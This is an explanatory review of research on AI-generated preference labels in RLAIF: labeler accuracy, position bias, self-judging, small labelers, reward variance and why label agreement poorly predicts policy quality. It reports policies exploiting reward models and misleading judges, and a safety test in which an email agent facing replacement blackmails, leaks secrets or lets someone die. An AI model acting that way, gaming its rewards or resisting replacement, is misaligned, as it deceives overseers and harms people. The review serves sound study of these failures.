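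| Labeler is right on | Labels worth as much as 1,000 from a labeler that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,800 |
| 68% | 4,900 |
| 60% | 16,000 |
| 55% | 64,000 |

This comparison of two labelers doesn't require knowing how often the human annotators were wrong. Independent human errors shrink 2a − 1 by the same factor for both labelers, so the factor cancels. Lee and colleagues measured label agreement of 78.0% for the Large labeler and 62.7% for the Extra-Small one, which makes one Large label worth about 4.9 Extra-Small labels. The 92,000 summary pairs with Extra-Small labels would then be worth about 19,000 pairs with Large labels, which is still a substantial dataset.

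The reward models' results roughly fit this prediction. The model trained on Extra-Small labels matched 66.4% of held-out human verdicts, although its labeler matched only 62.7%. The two figures come from different test data, but the difference probably favored the labeler, because its test included only pairs on which the annotator was very sure. The reward model trained on Large labels scored 74.2%, below its labeler's 78.0%. The gap between the two reward models was 7.8 points, about half the 15.3-point gap between their labelers.

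Errors from position bias are especially easy to average out. A reward model scores one summary at a time, without information about which one the labeler saw first, so it can't learn to copy the bias. The remaining 7.8-point gap could mean that Extra-Small also made consistent errors, or that it needed more pairs. Training reward models on different numbers of its labels would show which, because more labels can reduce only the effect of random errors.

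### When is judging easier than writing?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models can improve their answers by judging them. They used models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one. They compared the accuracy of the answers the model favored with the accuracy of all its answers, and called the difference the generation–verification gap.

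On maths problems, almost no method of judging helped the smallest models, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did improve. With the more reliable methods, the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved grew steadily with the computation used to train it.

Small models can fail to check answers even when the check is simple. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2 models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid means looking for repeated numbers. Qwen2-72B solved the puzzle in 9% of its attempts and in 26% of the attempts it favored. The three smaller models, up to 7B, gained essentially nothing from this selection. The researchers suggest that training data contains many worked examples of checking maths but few of checking Sudoku.

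Selecting the model's favored answers gave almost no gain on trivia questions at any size. Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly, and selection added less than one percentage point. This makes sense if a model can usually state the facts it knows and can't check answers about facts it doesn't know.

However, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can learn to recognize a fact, by confirming the right answer and rejecting a wrong one, before they can state it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the invented facts before they lost the ability to recognize them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores. They could recognize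 the right figures from some years but not recall them.

The difference may arise because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while the models in *Mind the Gap* had to reject wrong answers they had written themselves. A model tends to write answers to which it assigns a high probability, so it may be less likely to reject its own mistakes than someone else's. A model that labels its own responses is in the same position as the models in *Mind the Gap*.

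Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced the answer to a question in the training data, the models began to state the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A labeler that confirms both answers has little basis for preferring an up-to-date response to an outdated one.

### Recent models trained on their own verdicts

The best recent evidence from human evaluators is about short stories, which have no correct answer to check against. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using a frozen copy of the starting model as the labeler. The policy wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the labeler compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot was coherent. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the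 total weight.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, which means any two agreed about 80% of the time. In the study of fiction by reasoning models, two readers preferred the same story only 52% of the time, so the difference in quality seems to have been much easier to see here.

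Larger models gained more. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained models beat the versions they started from 54.6% of the time at 0.6B parameters and 75.2% at 14B. The labeler was always the same size as the policy, so this result fits the finding that larger models gain more from judging their own work.

Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the labeler should compare stories or score them separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4B model to the original.

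| Criteria used in training | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added one by one | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparisons were much better for stories, which seems to conflict with the success of separate scores for PaLM 2. But when Lee and colleagues replaced comparisons with scores, they also replaced a reward model trained in advance with a labeler that judged each response during training, and this second change may have produced the benefit. PaLM 2 Extra-Small was also far more prone to position bias than Qwen3-4B appears to be, so it had more to gain from avoiding comparisons.

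The type of question matters too. When Motwani and colleagues applied their method to medical conversations, comparing responses raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, and scoring each response separately raised it by 13.4%. The medical criteria were more concrete, such as whether a response lists the side effects of a treatment. A small model can check this without seeing a second response, whereas "a clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparison.

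Self-judging can also work for safety training in a much larger model. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, gave Qwen3.6-27B a written specification of good behavior. The model wrote about 14,000 ethical dilemmas with a rubric for each, answered them, and judged its answers against both the rubric and the specification. In one test, an email agent about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The average rate of such actions fell from 79.1% before training to 9.0% after reinforcement learning on the model's own verdicts.

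The model also improved without judging its own answers. In a comparison run, it answered a simpler set of prompts while shown the specification, and training on those unfiltered answers cut its rate of harmful actions to 11.6%. Choosing the best of 16 answers to the new dilemmas cut the rate to 3.8%, but some of the further improvement may come from the better prompts. A model that behaves well when shown the rules can therefore learn a lot by training without them, even if it never judges its own work.

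Whether the same labeler improved the model also depended on how specific its instructions were. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the general specification, the model became more likely to carry out harmful requests in another test, with its harm score rising from 22.6 to 26.7. When they included the rubrics, the score fell to 14.9.

### A tiny labeler trained on human labels

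A labeler can even be much smaller than the policy if it is first trained on human labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on half of Anthropic's dialogue data and had it label the other half. They used its labels to train policies 10 to 100 times its size, and compared them with the same policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

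A separate 7B reward model scored the policies' responses. A 1.3B policy trained with the tiny labeler scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for one trained with human labels. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference well within the variation between runs. GPT-4 also judged the two kinds of policy about equal, though on only 100 prompts. The tiny labeler did as well as an 8B one trained the same way, and slightly better than a prompted GPT-4.

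This is surprising because the tiny labeler agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. By the averaging argument, its labels should have been much less useful than human ones. Tao and Li therefore tested whether its errors were random. They reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same 60.6% agreement. The table shows the scores of the 1.3B policy, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

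| Labels used for training | Agreement with people | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| All of the tiny labeler's | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the tiny labeler's that contradict people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Only the randomly reversed human labels | 0% | 1.53 |

Even the tiny labeler's labels that contradicted people improved the policy, whereas randomly reversed labels made it worse. This is probably because the labeler mostly went wrong on pairs where the choice hardly mattered. On average, the response it chose scored 2.27 points higher than the other when it agreed with people, and only 0.36 points lower when it disagreed. In 44% of the disagreements, the response it chose scored higher.

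GPT-4's verdicts support this explanation. Tao and Li had it judge each of 100 pairs ten times. On pairs where the tiny labeler agreed with people, 84% of GPT-4's answers matched its majority verdict for the pair. Where the labeler and people disagreed, 66% did, which is close to the 62% or so that random guessing would give. A labeler with low agreement can therefore be useful if its errors are on pairs whose responses are close in quality.

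The main weakness of this evidence is that a reward model, not a person, scored the policies. If the reward model shares the tiny labeler's biases, the comparison is unfair to the human labels. Two other reward models gave similar results, but they could share those biases too.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) raise further doubts in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained OPT-125M as a labeler in two ways. The first used Tao and Li's method, which ranks responses by how much training raised the model's probability of writing them. This labeler agreed with people on only 52.1% of dialogue pairs, barely better than guessing. Tao and Li's own study found 60.6% agreement, and the gap may be due to differences in training data and settings. The second labeler, which output a score for each response, reached 63.8% in the new study.

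Yet policies trained with the original method did about as well as policies trained on human labels. This is hard to believe if the labels were only 52.1% accurate, because the averaging argument makes them worth about one forty-third as much as labels with 63.8% agreement. The measure used may explain the result. It was how often a reward model scored the trained policy's response above that of its SFT baseline. Each baseline learned to imitate the responses its labeler had chosen, so poor labels may have produced a weaker baseline that was easier to beat.

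### Giving confident labels more weight

If a small labeler's errors fall mostly on close pairs, those pairs should count for less in training. Afzali and colleagues multiplied each pair's contribution by

$$2\,(P - 0.5)$$

where P is the probability the labeler gave to the response it preferred. A label of 0.55 gets a weight of 0.1, and a label of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9. Across two model families and three training methods, this raised the policies' scores by about 3.4 percentage points on average compared with giving every label the same weight.

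With this weighting, policies trained using a labeler trained on 30% of the human labels did better on average than policies trained on all of them. The averages were 68.8% versus 66.4% for a 1.3B policy, and 70.6% versus 65.1% for a 7B one. But the 1.3B policy did two points worse on the full dialogue dataset, and each result comes from a single training run.

Part of the advantage may come from the weighting rather than the labels. Training on human labels weighted close calls and obvious choices equally. A fairer comparison would keep the human labels but weight them by the small labeler's confidence. If that gave the best results, the small labeler's main contribution would be identifying which pairs are worth learning from.

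### Ranking responses by who wrote them

For some purposes, a labeler may not be needed at all. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each prompt and always labeled the larger model's response as better. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The original developers of Tülu 3 had used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 of labeling by GPT-4o.

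| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen2.5 responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. The rule is crude because a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, but the policy still learned from it. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o made almost no difference to the average.

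The 3B model was about as capable overall as the policy before preference training, so the policy can't have improved just by imitating better answers. Geng and colleagues argue that it learned from the difference between the two responses. Mistakes that both small models make appear in both responses and largely cancel, leaving the things that the larger of the two does better.

They demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial preference. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they trained it to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading, because the comparison favored more headings without specifying how many.

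A larger difference between the two responses generally produced a better policy, up to a difference of about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Larger differences had little further effect. This suggests that a developer with a weak labeler should choose pairs that differ clearly, because the labeler will judge them more accurately and the policy will learn more from them.

The method did not always work. Training the policy to prefer the responses of a 72B Qwen2.5 model to those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, training it to avoid the rejected one discourages good behavior. The benchmarks also mostly test skills such as maths, knowledge and following instructions. Model size is a plausible guide to those skills, but probably a poor guide to which of two competent replies a person would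 prefer.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Averaging helps only if the labeler's errors point in different directions. Suppose that people have no preference between long and short responses to some kind of request, but the labeler picks the longer one 60% of the time. This could be chance in 100 labels, but in 92,000 it is a clear pattern, and the reward model will learn to score longer responses about 0.4 points higher. More labels make the reward model more certain to learn this bias, and a policy that trains against that reward model for long enough will exploit the bias.

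A labeler that shares the policy's weights is likely to share its blind spots. The policy may invent a fact because the model finds it plausible, and the same model will probably find it plausible again when judging the response. The models that Song and colleagues tested were generally lenient when rating their own answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, all of them gave 10 more often than any other score.

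General favoritism does little harm if both responses in a pair come from the same model, because it raises both scores equally. It matters more when a dataset mixes responses from several models, including the labeler. High ratings also make direct scoring less informative, although a probability-weighted average can still separate two responses that would both get a 10.

When a labeler misses its own errors, it is hard to tell whether it misses them because they are its own or because they are subtle. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models check individual steps in difficult maths solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors when checking its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so their errors may have been unusually hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, could not reliably find errors in the other two models'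 solutions.

Song and colleagues paired judges and writers of different sizes, and found that selection helped more with a stronger judge and less with a stronger writer. This is a problem for a fixed labeler whose policy keeps improving. A labeler that starts out equal to the policy becomes the weaker of the two as training succeeds, and the remaining errors are the ones that are hardest for it to detect.

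Replacing the labeler with the improved policy doesn't solve this. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models of 7B to 72B judge their own maths answers, trained them on the answers they accepted, and repeated the process. The benefit of judging almost disappeared after two or three rounds, and the larger models stalled about as soon as the smaller ones.

The formula for the gain helps explain why. If a model that writes good responses 30% of the time kept judging pairs with 66% accuracy, its share of good responses would rise to 37%, then 44%, then 52%, and keep rising. A stall at that stage means accuracy has fallen towards 50% on the remaining choices, or the model's attempts have become too similar to offer a choice. Song and colleagues found signs of both. Individual answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell. They suggest the models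 had rejected some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

The story-writing model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, far longer than with comparable methods. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, the stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Adding a new criterion at that point gave the labeler another quality to judge. People wrote these criteria, as they did the specification for the safety training, so both models depended on people to define a good response even though neither needed human labels.

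## Do more accurate labels produce a better policy?

Developers want a labeler and prompt that produce a good policy, but training a policy for every candidate prompt would take a lot of compute. They instead compare labelers and prompts by label agreement, which is easier to measure. This makes sense only if labels that match people's more often also train better policies.

Lee and colleagues tested this once, by training two summarization policies on PaLM 2 Large labels that differed only in the labeling prompt. Labels from the plainest prompt agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed preamble with chain-of-thought agreed 78.0% of the time. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

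The 59% is significantly different from 50%, so evaluators did prefer one of these two policies, but the better labels may not be the reason. Two training runs can produce different policies even from the same labels. Lee and colleagues also picked each final policy from four saved versions, using an AI judge and their own reading of a dozen examples. If label agreement had no effect, the policy with the better labels would still come out ahead half the time. The evidence would be much stronger if they had compared five pairs of policies and the one with the better labels had won every time, because chance alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

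The size of the effect is also hard to explain by agreement alone. The two policies had win rates of 63% and 67% against the SFT baseline, so a 1.9-point gain in label agreement came with a 4-point gain in win rate. When Lee and colleagues replaced the Large labeler with the Extra-Small one, agreement fell by 15.3 points but win rate fell by only 3. By the averaging argument for random errors, going from 76.1% to 78.0% agreement is equivalent to having about 15% more labels, which seems too little to produce such a clear preference. Either chance widened the gap, or the second prompt changed something in the labels that agreement doesn't measure.

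Luck could easily account for a difference of several points in win rate. The policy in the main experiments also learned from labels made with the detailed prompt and reasoning, but it beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 67% in this experiment. Either this was the same policy and the evaluators' verdicts shifted by 4 points between sessions, or it was a new training run and runs with the same labels can differ by that much. Lee and colleagues say that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

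### The more accurate reward model trained the less popular policy

In this test, the reward model behind the preferred policy matched fewer held-out human judgments than the other policy's reward model. The table compares these two policies with two other summarization policies from the same study. Where Lee and colleagues report two evaluations, the table includes both.

| Source of the labels | Label agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against the SFT baseline | Corrected for length |
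|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |
| Large, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| Extra-Small, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The reward models behind the three policies trained with AI labels differ in accuracy by more than 11 points, but the policies' corrected win rates all lie between 59% and 63%. Human labels produced the most accurate reward model and perhaps a slightly better policy, but evaluators who compared that policy directly with the main AI-labeled one preferred each half the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result.

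### Similar agreement, very different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained many more policies and used gpt-oss-120b in place of people, treating its scores from 0 to 9 as correct by definition. They trained Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores on about 164,000 examples. Some judges, with 1.7B to 14B parameters, learned to give a score immediately. Others, with up to 8B, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then were trained further with reinforcement learning. The judges supplied the rewards for training policies of 4B to 8B parameters, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

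The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of 738 examples. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so perfect agreement is 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, but without copying gpt-oss-120b's | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
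| 8B, copied reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell badly in the end |
| 8B, copied reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but uneven |
| 4B, long copied reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long copied reasoning of about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. They earned almost the maximum score from the judge while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. The 4B judge with long reasoning had lower agreement, but the grades of policies trained with it were still rising late in training. Three judges had agreement of about 86, within one point of each other, and the policies trained with them had three different outcomes.

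A larger judge that didn't reason delayed the decline in the policies' grades and raised their peak, but didn't prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues also penalized policies for moving away from their starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried prevented it. Size still mattered among the judges that reasoned. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the policies' grades also declined, although less severely than with a 1.7B judge that didn't reason.

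Rubrics improved agreement, the usual measure of label quality, but did not solve the problem. They raised the 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before it was trained as a judge, and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterwards.

The policies trained with reasoning judges earned their high grades partly by misleading the judges, including gpt-oss-120b. The experiment is good evidence that judges with similar agreement scores can differ greatly, but because no person rated the policies, it can't show which judge would train the policy that people like best.

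### Agreement on whose responses?

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on responses that other models had written before training began. By the end of training, the policies were writing responses unlike these, and a judge's accuracy on the earlier responses did little to predict its accuracy on the policies' own.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane. The reward model ranked the starting policy's choices accurately but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Three rounds of retraining the reward model, each giving more weight to the examples that the current policy was most likely to produce, brought the policy close to the best possible result.

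In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a large difference between the two kinds of accuracy even before the policy had changed. They trained reward models for a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The training pairs came partly from the policy's own responses and partly from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment.

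| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The reward model that performed best on the public pairs was the worst at ranking the responses it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one produced poor policies, which tended to exploit the reward.

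The same thing could explain the reversed ranking in Lee and colleagues' study. They measured reward model accuracy on summaries from the OpenAI dataset, so the model that scored 74.2% there may have been better at ranking the summaries their own policy wrote. They don't report accuracy on those. A developer can check a labeler's accuracy on the policy's outputs by comparing its labels with human judgments on a few hundred pairs, and repeat the check later in training.

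### How far apart the rewards are

The last column of the table measures a property that accuracy ignores. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the differences between the rewards for its responses to the same prompt. If those rewards are nearly equal, it learns slowly, even when their order is perfect. Reward variance captures this. For two responses y and y′ that the policy writes to one prompt, it is

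$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write each of three responses. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank every pair correctly, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance.

Razin and colleagues tested an extreme case by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order. Because the order was unchanged, the resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models, which ranked at most 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. One of those models even worked better than ArmoRM itself for the first couple of passes through the data.

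Accuracy became more important with longer training. Policies trained with the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. After one pass in the first experiment, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but this comes from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased the rewards it assigned more than training with any other model did, for every policy. But that model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

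The rewards have to separate the policy's typical responses from one another. Multiplying every reward by ten would not help, because Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Position bias in a labeler probably makes the responses harder to separate, because it pulls the soft labels of close pairs towards 0.5, and two responses from the same policy are often close.

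### Errors that agreement cannot detect

Two labelers can have the same label agreement and teach a reward model very different things. Suppose that people are evenly split on 30% of pairs, and that both labelers match them on 90% of the rest. On the evenly split pairs, the first labeler guesses at random and the second always picks the longer response. Either way, they match a human annotator half the time on those pairs, so both score

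$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 78\%$$

The first labeler's guesses cancel out over many pairs, but the second labeler's choices teach the policy to write longer responses. Checking how often each labeler picks the longer response on these test pairs would reveal the difference. Adding more pairs would not, because the bias doesn't affect the score.

A much weaker bias can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers human annotators whose temporary state shifts their judgments slightly, so that a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. The reward model would learn a score gap of only 0.12 between the two responses. But if the shift favors the same style across a class of prompts, reinforcement learning can amplify it.

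Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are. Most of the studies cover subjects such as maths and code, where a response is right or wrong. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous and can ruin training even if they are rare at first.

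How consistently an error is rewarded also matters. In controlled tests from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a policy collapsed completely when one irrelevant feature was always wrongly rewarded. When the feature was rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit it. These results are less reassuring for standard RLAIF, because a reward model learns the average of many labels and would turn an error that occurs half the time into a smaller bonus that the policy gets every time.

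*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied models that reward their own answers, and compared the effects of different types of reward error at the same overall error rate. Errors that depended on the policy did more damage than errors independent of it, and rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. In an arithmetic test, correcting every missed reward helped less than correcting only some of the undeserved rewards. A wrong preference label combines both errors, since it rewards the worse response and penalizes the better one.

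Using several labelers removes such errors only if the labelers make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

A labeler can also pick the right response because of a feature that has little to do with quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A labeler that picks the first reply because of its bullet points gets the label right, but a policy trained on its labels can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

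Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly identical label accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and RRM-32B, a specialized judge, scored 74.7%. They were just as close on two other benchmarks. But a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B supplied the rewards, and got much worse when RRM-32B did.

To look for a cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' written reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B did so for 59%. Across all the judges they used to train policies, label accuracy correlated with the policy's average benchmark score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the dataset. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also right.

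That contrast is probably exaggerated. The study trained policies with only a few judges, whose label accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied by just three points, so accuracy was unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons, and on two of the three datasets it saw the correct label first. There can be several good reasons to prefer a response, and the reason a judge writes down may not be what produced its verdict.

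Still, the result suggests how reasoning could improve a policy without raising label agreement. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was no more accurate than the ordinary one (72.5% against 72.8%), but a smaller share of its correct verdicts had wrong reasons (35% against 45%). For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, that share was higher with reasoning mode (30%) than without it (25%).

Training a judge on labels alone can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both the label and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the rate of wrong reasons fell to 29%. The policy trained with that judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the labels-only judge and 53.9 before any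 of this training.

### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes count against a labeler's accuracy but hardly affect the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for simplified policies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training usually moves the policy away from both. Errors about responses that the policy almost never writes also make little difference.

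Underrating a mediocre response can even help. A policy that often writes mediocre responses and rarely writes excellent ones may settle on the mediocre ones, then take a very long time to find anything better. Shang and colleagues showed this by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

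They also trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, again using a separate reward model as the standard. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored mistakes about responses that scored below the policy's average, but the correlation still didn't reach 0.4.

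Accuracy better predicts how useful a reward model will be when the model only chooses among responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, a task in which only the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, the policy's performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. A developer can therefore rely more on label agreement when choosing a labeler to filter responses than when choosing one to train a policy.
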